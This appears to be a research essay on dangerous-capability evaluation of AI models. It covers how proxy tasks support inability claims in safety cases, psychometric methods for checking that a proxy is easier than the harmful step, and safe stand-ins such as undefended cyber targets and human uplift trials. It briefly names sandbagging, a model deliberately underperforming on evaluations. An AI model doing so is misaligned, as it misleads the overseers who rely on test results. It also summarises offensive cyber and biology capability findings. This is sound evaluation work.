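# Testing Dangerous Capability Proxies Against Results From Many AI Models

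## What a proxy task is meant to prove

Developers of advanced AI models, and public bodies including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), test models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a terrorist develop a biological weapon. Evaluators cannot test these directly by letting the model try, so they give it a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the harmful one. They use the result to judge whether the model could carry out the harmful step, the real action in a threat scenario that the proxy represents. If the model fails the proxy, they may make an inability claim, which is the conclusion that it could not carry out the harmful step even with its safeguards removed.

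*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from cybersecurity. The outcome to prevent is an AI system stealing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of a more powerful system. The harmful step is getting into the developer's servers through the network, which the AI system would have to do to steal the weights. As a proxy for this step, evaluators give the model a list of relevant information and ask it to find authentication vulnerabilities, which are flaws in how a server checks who is logging in. A model that cannot find such a flaw even when given this information presumably cannot break into a real server, where it would have to gather the information first.

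Inability claims matter because developers have relied on them when deciding to release models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) observed that developers at the time based this argument largely on inability claims, often without spelling the argument out.

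### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues do spell it out. With the server example filled in, their argument runs as follows.

1. A red team, people who play the attacker, has worked out how users or the model itself could cause the bad outcome if the model were unrestricted, for instance if anyone could download it. Here the strategy is to enter the servers through the network.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks with the intention that a model unable to do them is also unable to carry out those strategies.
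3. The model fails the proxies even after fine-tuning, meaning further training for the purpose. The red team might find authentication flaws itself and train the model on a record of how it did so.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has on the proxies. It may not: the demonstrations may be too few, or may teach a route that suits people better than the model.
5. The model will stay unable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns from experience or somebody modifies it.
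6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people, and the AI systems, that might cause the harm. It will certainly miss some, so the developer needs a margin of safety.

Premises 3 and 4 concern elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look incapable. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, against simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. One AISI task, The Last Ones, takes a human expert about 20 hours, and according to The Decoder, a technology news site, no model in the study could solve it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10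 million tokens would have recorded only failures on this task, and those failures would mostly have reflected the budget rather than the models' abilities.

In cases that need a demanding standard, Goemans and colleagues say evaluators should keep revising the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement. Evaluators must also rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

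### The ordering claim

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Clymer and colleagues word as an intention. The red team intends the proxies to have a property that can be stated as an ordering claim: any model able to do the harmful step would also pass the proxy. If that is true, a model that fails the proxy cannot do the harmful step, which is the conclusion evaluators want to draw.

Without the ordering claim, the evaluators can't infer from a failed test that the model would fail at the real task. Suppose the red team builds its test around a hardened login system that defeats most professionals, while the real server still accepts its default password. A model could fail the test and get into the server on its first attempt. Even if the evaluators had fine-tuned the model thoroughly and elicited its full capabilities, and the red team had thought of every strategy, they would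 be wrong to conclude that it couldn't get in, because failing a hard task doesn't show that a model would fail an easier one.

The claim is safest when the proxy is a part of the harmful step that every attacker must complete. Finding an authentication flaw doesn't quite meet that condition, because an attacker can also steal a password or trick an employee into revealing one. For most proxies, someone has to judge that the proxy is easier than the harmful step, and that judgment has to hold for AI models, whether or not it holds for people.

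The cyber template of Goemans and colleagues shows where this judgment fits in a full safety case. The template starts from a general objective (no unacceptable cyber risk) and breaks it into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one risk model, an AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The template then derives proxy tasks from each risk model, and evaluations from the proxy tasks. The proxy tasks here are two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a practice system to recover a hidden string of text, the flag.

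Claim C4.x concerns the adequacy of the proxies, including both the choice of tasks and the thresholds for passing them. Goemans and colleagues count the proxies as adequate if a model's failure to reach the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern, which is close to the ordering claim. Claim C5.1, one level down, covers only the tasks and has a looser standard. The tasks should be strong indicators of real-world ability, either because they resemble the necessary steps of the attack or because they predict success at those steps. The evidence may come from experiments or expert opinion.

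A strong indicator can still be too hard. Imagine ten models, of which the best five can do the harmful step and the best two can pass the proxy. The results correlate at 0.5, and every model that passes the proxy is dangerous. But three models fail the proxy and can still do the harmful step, so a claim of inability based on the proxy would be wrong for those three. An overly hard proxy would also suit an evaluator who wants the model to do badly, and Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive, perhaps a commercial one, to pick such tasks.

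Their template relies on an ordering in a second place. They ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that a system unable to help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumes that what is unsophisticated for a human attacker is easy for a model.

### How experts set the order

In practice, experts in the field usually decide the order. For example, in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published by Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) sorted 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from the security firm Pattern Labs into four levels, based on how skilled an attacker would need to be. They assigned the levels using "expert judgment and calibration with public tasks". They then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowing it 30 interactions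 per challenge, each limited to one command.

| Level | Meaning | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Straightforward; checks that the model can follow instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Common vulnerabilities in new settings; within reach of practitioners with limited experience | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining exploits | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and non-trivial implementation; challenging even for experienced practitioners | 1 of 12 |

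Rodriguez and colleagues judged from these results that the model lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The success rate fell from level to level, as the experts expected, but the order did not hold for individual tasks, because the model solved one hard challenge while failing four easy ones. Results from a single model cannot show whether that was luck or a mistake in the grading.

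When the model failed, it often made simple syntax errors, such as using the wrong command options. It succeeded on 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and attribution) but only 6.25% of those in vulnerability exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that operational security challenges may depend less on long sequences of perfect syntax. An expert who rates challenges by how skilled an attacker must be is unlikely to rate one as harder because it involves a lot of exact typing.

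### For and against human judgment

Expert judgment is still a good place to start because it is available before any model has succeeded. If every model fails two tasks, the results cannot show which is harder. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026), which estimated task difficulty from model results, left out the challenges in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, that no model had solved, because the estimates would have been unreliable. Those unsolved tasks are the ones that matter to anyone claiming that models lack a capability. In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the security firm Irregular reports that the leading models scored near zero on its "hard" challenges, which call for expert-level skills, until mid-2025 and then reached roughly 60% by late fall. Until scores began to rise, human judgment was about the only way to rank those challenges by difficulty.

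Timed human baselines have the further advantage that they don't change when new models come out. Human time also indicates how hard a task is for models, at least over a wide range. Liu and colleagues used an item response model, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Their test-takers were AI models, and their timed tasks ranged from single computer actions to AI research engineering. The difficulty they inferred from the models' results rose with the logarithm of human completion time, which accounted for about four fifths of the variation (R² = 0.81). There are few baselines for the longest tasks, however. AISI concedes that its longer estimates rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

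The argument against this is that some tasks that are easy for people are hard for models, and the reverse. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied an item response model to six sets of exam-style questions, with results from more than 4,000 language models on each. It compared how difficult the questions were for models with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems, and in another set longer answers went with slightly easier questions.

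This probably doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, though it seems to. Answer length is a crude measure of how hard a task is for people, much cruder than timing them. The range of difficulty also matters, because any sensible measure will separate a one-minute task from an eight-hour one, whereas questions from a single exam are close in difficulty. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of office and professional computer work, found both patterns. Success fell to zero on the tasks that take people longest, yet agents (models that act through software tools) often failed tasks that people find easy.

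*The Shared Word* (November 2026) shows how much difficulty for people can differ from difficulty for models. It tested both on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people got right, so the human ranking had some predictive value. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. The researchers examined these puzzles by hand and found no single cause. Three judgments are weak evidence that a puzzle is hard for people, and word puzzles are very different from hacking. Still, an expert ordering of harmful tasks by difficulty would fail if a step that baffled people were similarly manageable for a model.

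Hacking contests show the same mismatch. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 17 newly written challenges to human teams and to 12 combinations of agent software and model in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. On one challenge, about 92% of the agents succeeded, compared with 44% of the human teams. The humans did better at reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). Many of the human players had an AI assistant available, so this is not a clean comparison between humans and AI.

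An agent failed one reverse-engineering challenge after using up its budget trying to run a program with a graphical window in a test environment that had no display. A human with a screen could have opened the program easily. The agent later solved the challenge when a person steered it towards reading the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and prompted it to look further.

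Experts can reliably rank tasks by difficulty when the tasks are far apart, but much less reliably when they are close. A useful proxy has to be close to the harmful step. If it is far easier, models will pass it long before they are dangerous, and an evaluator can no longer cite a failure as evidence that a model can't do the harmful step. Because human judgment handles such close comparisons badly, evaluators should check the claimed order against the results of many models.

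Three methods can help with that check. The first is a difficulty ladder, a series of tasks ranging from easy ones to nearly the harmful step, which shows where each model stops and whether models fail in the order the experts predicted. The second is item response models, which Liu et al. and Kordi et al. used on ordinary benchmarks. These can estimate from many models' results how hard a proxy is compared with tasks nearer the harm. The third is to conclude that a model is incapable only if it fails several dissimilar proxies, since a missing display might spoil one test but is much less likely to spoil them all.

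## Stating the ordering claim so that model results can refute it

To check an ordering claim against the results of many models, evaluators first have to settle what they mean by "easier". The word covers three claims of very different strength, and a safety case can slide from one to another without anyone noticing. "The proxy is easier than the harmful step" could mean any of these:

- The every-model version: any model that can do the harmful step also passes the proxy.
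- The every-level version: at any given level of ability, a model is likelier to pass the proxy than to do the harmful step.
- The average version: across a whole group of models, more of them pass the proxy than can do the harmful step.

If there are no ties, each version implies the ones below it but not the ones above it. An inability claim requires the every-model version. Evaluators often have evidence only for the average version, because that is what a table of success rates provides.

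### What a single failure proves

Only the every-model version lets evaluators infer inability from one failure.

Even if the every-level version is true, a model that fails the proxy may still succeed at the harmful step. Suppose half of all models are strong and half are weak. A strong model passes the proxy with probability 0.9 and succeeds at the harmful step with probability 0.6. For a weak model the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, so the proxy is easier at both levels. Suppose also that among models of equal ability, success on one task is independent of success on the other, which is a standard assumption in test theory. Seven out of eight proxy failures then come from weak models, so a model that fails the proxy has a ⅛ × 0.6 + ⅞ × 0.1, or about 16%, chance of succeeding at the harmful step. Before the test the chance was 35%, so the failure is evidence that the model can't do the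 harmful step, but it doesn't rule out success. If the evaluators already know from other tests that the model is strong, as developers of frontier models usually do, the failure doesn't change the estimate, which stays at 60%.

The average version supports even less. Suppose 27 of 40 models pass the proxy and 12 of the 40 can do the harmful step. The averages are the same whether those 12 are all among the 27 that passed or all among the 13 that failed. In the second case, failing the proxy would be a sign of danger.

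### Guttman scales and surmise relations

Psychologists have worked with the every-model version since the 1940s and call it a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman. In a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes a harder item also passes every easier one. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur, 2003) gives an invented example from political participation, in which everyone who runs for office also goes to party meetings, and everyone who goes to party meetings also votes for sheriff. You can then tell from a person's total score exactly which of these things they do.

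A Guttman scale puts all its items in a single line, which is more than an ordering claim requires. Knowledge space theory, a mathematical account of what students know, offers a closer match because it can leave some pairs of problems unordered. *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* (Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues, 1990) defines a surmise relation, in which problem *q* can be surmised from problem *t* if a correct answer to *t* lets a teacher conclude that the student could also solve *q*. The theory calls the set of problems a student can solve the student's knowledge state. In a structure built from a surmise relation, every state that contains *t* must also contain *q* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015, *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*). With just a proxy and a harmful step, the four conceivable states are neither, the proxy alone, both, and the harmful step alone, and the ordering claim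 rules out the harmful step alone.

Falmagne and colleagues get their first draft of these relations from experienced teachers, much as red teams get theirs from security experts. They ask the teacher to imagine a student who has just failed one problem, and whether it is "practically certain" that the student will fail another. Evaluators want to draw the same inference from a failed proxy. But Falmagne and colleagues treat the teacher's answers only as a draft to test against data. They tested one teacher's judgments about five arithmetic problems against the answers of 497 high school students in New York, fitting simpler and simpler models until only nine possible states remained. Early versions allowed for students who could work out 30% of 34 but couldn't multiply 58.7 by 0.94, and the final version fit the data without them. Here the data supported a stricter order than the starting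 one. For a dangerous capability, the serious mistake is the opposite one, where the expert asserts an order that AI models don't follow.

The same paper warns about tasks that can be solved in more than one way. A student who can solve a system of linear equations might use determinants, invert a matrix, or eliminate variables one by one. Success doesn't reveal which method the student used, so none of these skills alone can serve as a proxy for the task. Likewise, a model that breaks into a server may have found an authentication flaw or stolen a password. Falmagne and colleagues therefore also ask teachers whether failing a set of problems entails failing another problem. An ordering claim can hold for a pair of proxies, meaning that a model that fails both will fail the task, even if it holds for neither proxy alone.

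### Invariant item ordering

The every-level version comes from the Dutch mathematician and political scientist Robert Mokken. His book *A Theory and Procedure of Scale Analysis* (1971) treats the Guttman scale as "the deterministic model" and then moves on to models in which people respond with some probability. One of these, the model of double monotonicity, has two main requirements. The chance of passing an item must never fall as ability rises, and the items must keep the same order of difficulty for everyone. Psychometricians now call the second property invariant item ordering. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2017), in *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis*, define it as an ordering that is the same, apart from ties, at every value of the ability θ. For a proxy and a harmful step, it means that

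P(does the harmful step | θ) ≤ P(passes the proxy | θ) for every θ.

They add that real data often lack this property, since two success curves can both rise with ability and still cross. A proxy could be easier than the harmful step for weak models and harder for strong ones. Results from a panel of mostly weak models would then still confirm the average version of the ordering claim.

Even where the property holds, some models will fail the proxy and manage the harmful step. The Rasch model, one of the simplest item response models, gives an idea of how many. Take only the models that succeed at exactly one of the two tasks. From the formulas that van Schuur sets out, the ratio of those that succeed only at the harmful step to those that succeed only at the proxy is

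e^(−α(δ_H − δ_P)),

where δ_H and δ_P are the difficulties of the harmful step and the proxy, and α is the discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. This ratio is the same at every level of ability. With α = 1 and a difficulty gap of 2, there is one such model for about every seven that pass only the proxy. With a gap of 5, there is one for every 148. As α grows without limit the ratio falls to zero, each success curve becomes a step, and the Rasch model turns into a Guttman scale. So an evaluator can get from the every-level version to something near the every-model version in two ways, with tasks that discriminate very sharply or with a proxy that is much easier than the harmful step, though a proxy that easy is of little use.

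### Counting exceptions

To check the every-model version, evaluators need a stand-in, a task or record as close to the harmful step as they can safely observe. They give the proxy and the stand-in to a model panel, the set of models whose results they use for calibration. Each model falls into one of four cells based on its results on the two. Here is an invented panel of 40 models.

| | Passes the stand-in | Fails the stand-in | Total |
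|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the proxy | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Fails the proxy | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The bottom-left cell counts the exceptions, which are models that fail the proxy but pass the stand-in. Van Schuur calls it the "error cell", and in a perfect scale it is empty. The other three cells are compatible with the ordering claim. One of them holds the 15 models that passed only the proxy, a result we would expect if the proxy is the easier task.

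None of the 13 models in this panel that failed the proxy passed the stand-in, but the true rate of such exceptions may not be zero. The rate is calculated over proxy failures because an evaluator whose model has failed the proxy wants to know how often such models pass the stand-in anyway. If the true exception rate is *p* and the models are independent, the chance of seeing no exceptions among 13 failures is (1 − *p*)^13. This chance drops to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 0.21. The 95% upper bound on the exception rate is therefore about 21%, so these results don't rule out that one in five models that fail the proxy would pass the stand-in.

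The 27 models that passed the proxy could not have been exceptions, so the calculation should exclude them. Dividing by all 40 models would give a bound of about 7%, roughly a third of the correct value. The evaluators would need 59 independent proxy failures without an exception to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

One genuine exception refutes the claim that the ordering holds for every model. Evaluators may then want to claim instead that exceptions are rare, in which case they should state the rate. With one exception among the 13 failures, the upper bound would rise to about 32%.

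### Why the usual statistics are too lenient

Psychometricians have measures of how well data fit an order, but they designed them for a different purpose. Loevinger's coefficient of homogeneity, H, compares the number of exceptions with the number expected by chance. In van Schuur's worked example, 20 of 100 people pass the harder item and 40 fail the easier one, so the number expected by chance is 20 × 40 / 100 = 8. The data contain two exceptions, so H = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Mokken's rule of thumb is to accept an item if its H is above 0.30. With the same totals, five exceptions would give an H of 0.375, which is above that threshold even though a quarter of the people who passed the harder item had failed the easier one.

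The coefficient of reproducibility is looser still. It is one minus the number of errors divided by the total number of responses. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (He, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2015) traces to Guttman the convention that a scale is acceptable at 0.90. Forty models taking two tasks produce 80 responses. If four of the 12 models that passed the stand-in had failed the proxy, and each counted as two errors, the coefficient would be 0.90, and the scale would be acceptable even though a third of the most capable models had contradicted the ordering. That threshold may be fine for ranking students by total score, but it would be reckless to rely on it when inferring from a failed test that a model lacks a capability.

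McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two pass rates from the same test-takers, but it checks only the average version of the claim. It compares the number of models that pass only the proxy with the number that pass only the stand-in. In the panel above, these counts are 15 and 0, and the test rejects equality (p < 0.001). If instead 27 models passed only the proxy, 12 passed only the stand-in, one failed both and none passed both, the pass rates would still be 27 of 40 and 12 of 40. McNemar's test would still find the proxy significantly easier (p around 0.02), even though every model that passed the stand-in failed the proxy.

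### Related models and weak models

The 21% bound assumes that the 13 proxy failures are independent, and they probably aren't. Developers release one base model in several sizes and versions, other people fine-tune it, and some models are trained on the outputs of others. Models with a common origin tend to fail the same tasks. If the 13 failures come from five families, and models in the same family always behave alike, the evaluators have only five independent observations, and the upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%.

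Most panels will fall in between. Survey statisticians use an approximation in which *n* observations in groups of average size *m* count as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation within a group. With 13 failures, five families and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about seven observations and a bound of about 34%. But the correlation can't be estimated from a panel with no exceptions, because such a panel contains no information about whether exceptions cluster in families. Evaluators would have to estimate it from other tasks or assume the worst case. Assuming the worst case seems right to me when there are few families, but that is a choice, so they should report both bounds.

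Including weak models can make the upper bound misleadingly low. Suppose the evaluators add 100 small, old models that can do nothing useful in cybersecurity. All 100 fail both tasks, so the number of proxy failures rises from 13 to 113 and the upper bound falls below 3%. That bound is correct for this mix of models, but the evaluators already knew that weak models would fail the stand-in, and they want to know about a strong new model that has failed the proxy. It would be better to count only models that failed the proxy but had a realistic chance at the stand-in, for example because they solved other tasks of nearly the same difficulty. If only four of the original 13 qualify, the bound is about 53%.

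Evaluators can also report the exceptions as a share of the models that passed the stand-in. None of the 12 models that passed it failed the proxy, which gives an upper bound of about 22%. Adding weak models can't improve this figure, because they never pass the stand-in. The figure measures how often the proxy misses a capable model. The equivalent for a medical test is the share of sick people it misses, rather than the share of people with a negative result who are sick.

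### Noise in single runs

A model's results vary from run to run, and a capable model will sometimes fail because it mistypes a command. Students also fail problems they can solve, so *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* gives each problem two probabilities, one that a student who can solve it makes a careless error and one that a student who can't solve it guesses correctly. In the New York data, Falmagne and colleagues estimated careless-error rates between 13% and 44%. They suspected that time pressure raised the rates, since the students had 40 minutes for 24 problems.

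A capable model that fails the proxy because of a careless error is a false exception to the ordering claim. If the claim is true and each of the 12 capable models in the panel passes the proxy in 90% of runs, then with one run per model the chance of at least one false exception is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. At an error rate of 37%, the estimate for multiplying two decimals, evaluators should expect four or five false exceptions. Evaluators can also create false exceptions by giving models a smaller budget for the proxy than for the stand-in.

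Repeated runs remove most of this noise. If the evaluators allow five independent runs and count any success as a pass, a model with a 90% success rate will fail the proxy only once in 100,000 tries. A model that fails all five runs and still passes the stand-in is almost certainly a real exception. But repeats also give a model more chances to guess correctly. On a multiple-choice stand-in with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 76% chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts. Guessing matters much less in a capture-the-flag challenge, where a model is very unlikely to guess the flag.

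Noise can also hide exceptions. If a model fails the proxy but succeeds at the stand-in in a fifth of its runs, it will usually fail a single run of the stand-in. Evaluators will then record it as failing both, even though an attacker could try again. Rerunning only the apparent exceptions won't reveal these hidden ones, so evaluators should fix the number of runs beforehand and use it for every model.

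### Models that fail everything

Suppose the 12 best models in the panel had also failed the stand-in, so that 27 models pass only the proxy and 13 fail both. There are still no exceptions among the 13 proxy failures, so the upper bound is still 21%. But no proxy can have exceptions when no model passes the stand-in, so the evaluators would have got the same bound with any other task that 13 models fail, such as a hard chess problem. You can see the problem in the other rate, which becomes zero out of zero.

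Only models that passed at least one of the two tests provide evidence. All 12 models that passed the stand-in also passed the proxy, which supports the ordering claim because any of them could have refuted it by failing the proxy. The 15 that passed only the proxy rule out the reverse claim, that any model able to pass the proxy could also pass the stand-in.

This is awkward for inability claims, because often no earlier model could carry out the harmful step either. In that case, no model would pass a stand-in exactly as hard as that step, and evaluators would have no passes to learn from. They need a stand-in that some models already pass, which usually means accepting a task that is easier than the harmful step or differs from it in some other way.

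## Choosing a safe stand-in for the harmful step

Having forty models attack a real hospital network would be dangerous and illegal, so an evaluator has to check an ordering claim against results from a safe stand-in. The four main options are a benign task that needs the same skill, a realistic target with some defences removed, records of what people later did with a model, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI.

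A stand-in is rarely exactly as hard as the harmful step, and whether it is easier or harder affects what the results show. Suppose it is easier, so that every model able to do the harmful step also passes the stand-in. If every model that passes the stand-in also passes the proxy, the ordering claim follows. However, a model that passes the stand-in and fails the proxy might be a false alarm, because it would count as an exception even if it couldn't do the harmful step. Suppose instead that the stand-in is harder, so that any model that passes it could also do the harmful step. Every exception is then genuine, but finding no exceptions is weaker evidence for the claim. Some models may be able to do the harmful step but not the stand-in, and if they fail the proxy, the evaluators won't notice that they are exceptions.

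False reassurance is the worse mistake for an inability claim, so evaluators should prefer a stand-in that is too easy over one that is too hard. The stand-in can't be very easy, though, because the proxy has to be easier than the stand-in, and a very easy proxy is of little use. The claim that the stand-in is easier than the harmful step is also an ordering claim that someone has to justify.

| Stand-in | What success shows | How it tends to err |
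|---|---|---|
| Benign task needing the same skill | The model has the skill | Either way, depending on what the two tasks don't share |
| Realistic target with defences removed | The model can do the core of the attack | Too easy, so false alarms |
| Records of later use | Somebody got the result using the model | Silence looks like inability; heavy spending looks like capability |
| Trial with and without AI | The model makes people more successful | Usually too hard, because users get less out of the model than it can give |

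### Benign tasks that need the same skill

Benign tasks, such as written virology questions, take few resources to run on every model in the panel. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Such a score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that it could get a novice through the laboratory work.

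A benign task usually leaves out some of what makes the harmful step hard, such as staying hidden or obtaining controlled materials. This makes the benign task easier, which is the safer way for it to differ. But it can also have difficulties that the harmful step lacks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks that models frequently failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The auditors found material faults in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of these tasks. A model that fails a faulty stand-in may well have the skill. If it does, and it has also failed the proxy, the evaluators will record two failures when they should have recorded an exception.

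### Realistic targets with defences removed

This option makes it easiest to justify the claim that the stand-in is easier than the harmful step, because evaluators build the stand-in by removing obstacles. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the Linux kernel. They gave each AI agent an input that triggers the flaw and asked it to develop a working exploit, an attack that runs code without permission. To succeed, the agent had to retrieve a secret string it was not authorised to access, and a second AI agent had to confirm that the first had used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues set up each vulnerability both with and without standard defences.

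With the defences off and a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 vulnerabilities and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Turning the defences on reduced success substantially, though not to zero. An undefended target therefore overstates what models can do against a protected one, and evaluators who use it can expect false alarms. When a model fails the proxy but breaks into the undefended target, they can help rule out a false alarm by checking whether it also breaks into the defended one.

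Evaluators should be more careful when interpreting failures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the benchmark creators' estimate that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow an attacker to run code at all, even without the defences. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 17% of the full set but roughly 27% of the feasible ones. Some failures may also reflect a lack of effort. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 vulnerabilities, compared with 15 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but its runs averaged 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so it may have given up early.

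Most simulated networks also have no one defending them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured how much difference an active defender makes, using AI agents on both sides. The attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100% on static networks, and from 0% to 55% when defending agents were added. In a military intelligence scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. Adding a defender makes the stand-in more realistic, but the result then depends on how good the defender is, so two evaluators using different defenders could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

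Evaluators can also make the network harder to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title, tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network still had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Even so, a test of an ordering claim needs passes like these, and evaluators can now look for proxies that either of the two successful models fails.

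### Records of what people later did

Once a model is in use, evaluators can compare its test results with what people achieve with it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partner organisations through the Project Glasswing initiative to find and fix flaws in their software. In June, Epoch AI compared the model's benchmark scores with the partners' results. The model was around seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's combined index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The number of vulnerabilities rated High or Critical at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

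The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, whereas the real-world vulnerability counts reflect how many flaws people found. The benchmarks may therefore not have predicted the counts, even though they appear to have. Epoch AI treats exploitation and discovery separately, and it considers the leap in exploitation much better established than any leap in discovery.

Spending rose at the same time as capability. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the partners may have found more flaws because they searched harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large body of code. To separate the two explanations,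 someone would have to run old and new models on the same code with equal budgets.

The curl library, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, is an exception to the general rise. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI code scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Epoch AI interprets this as evidence that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. But if few were left, even a much more capable model would have found few.

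The partners' accounts are mostly favourable, but the partners received free credits and aren't neutral. The counts for April and May will probably grow, because vulnerabilities take time to appear in public records.

In the table of exceptions, records can place a model among those that pass the stand-in, although the result also depends partly on the people and budget behind it. Records can't place a model among those that fail, because a lack of reported successes may mean that nobody tried, or that the people who succeeded were criminals and kept quiet. One well-documented case of somebody using a model for the real thing after it had failed the proxy could refute an ordering claim. But evaluators can't use records to estimate how often models that fail the proxy are dangerous, because they don't know which of those models lack the ability.

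### Trials with and without AI

In a human trial, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without AI and compare their success. This is the most direct stand-in when the threat is a person who gets help from a model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research institute RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges that formed three complete attack chains, and half of them had AI tools. Most of the gains from AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion rates by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

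RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given up to eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people intervened only when a process hung.

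An evaluator who had used the human trial as a stand-in would have recorded the 2025 models as failing the harder chains, which might have been wrong even for those models. RAND changed both the model and the way of using it, so the second result doesn't show how well an agent built on a 2025 model would have done. Half of the trial's participants with AI also had a request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. An inability claim is about a model without safeguards, so refusals make a trial's estimate of the model's ability too low.

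The agent's successes, on the other hand, could overstate its ability. The targets were passive systems with nobody defending them, and in one case an AI model used progress that another model had left on the target. Evaluators need to reset the target between runs, or a weak model could pass because a stronger one had gone first.

In biology, researchers can compare text-based scores with a laboratory trial from the same period. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from a genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared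 with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The effect on written problems was much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both studies offered o3, Claude Opus 4 and models from the Gemini 2.5 series, so differences between models probably don't explain much of the gap. The comparison is rough, because one ratio is for correct answers and the other for completed laboratory tasks, and only ten people answered most of the written questions.

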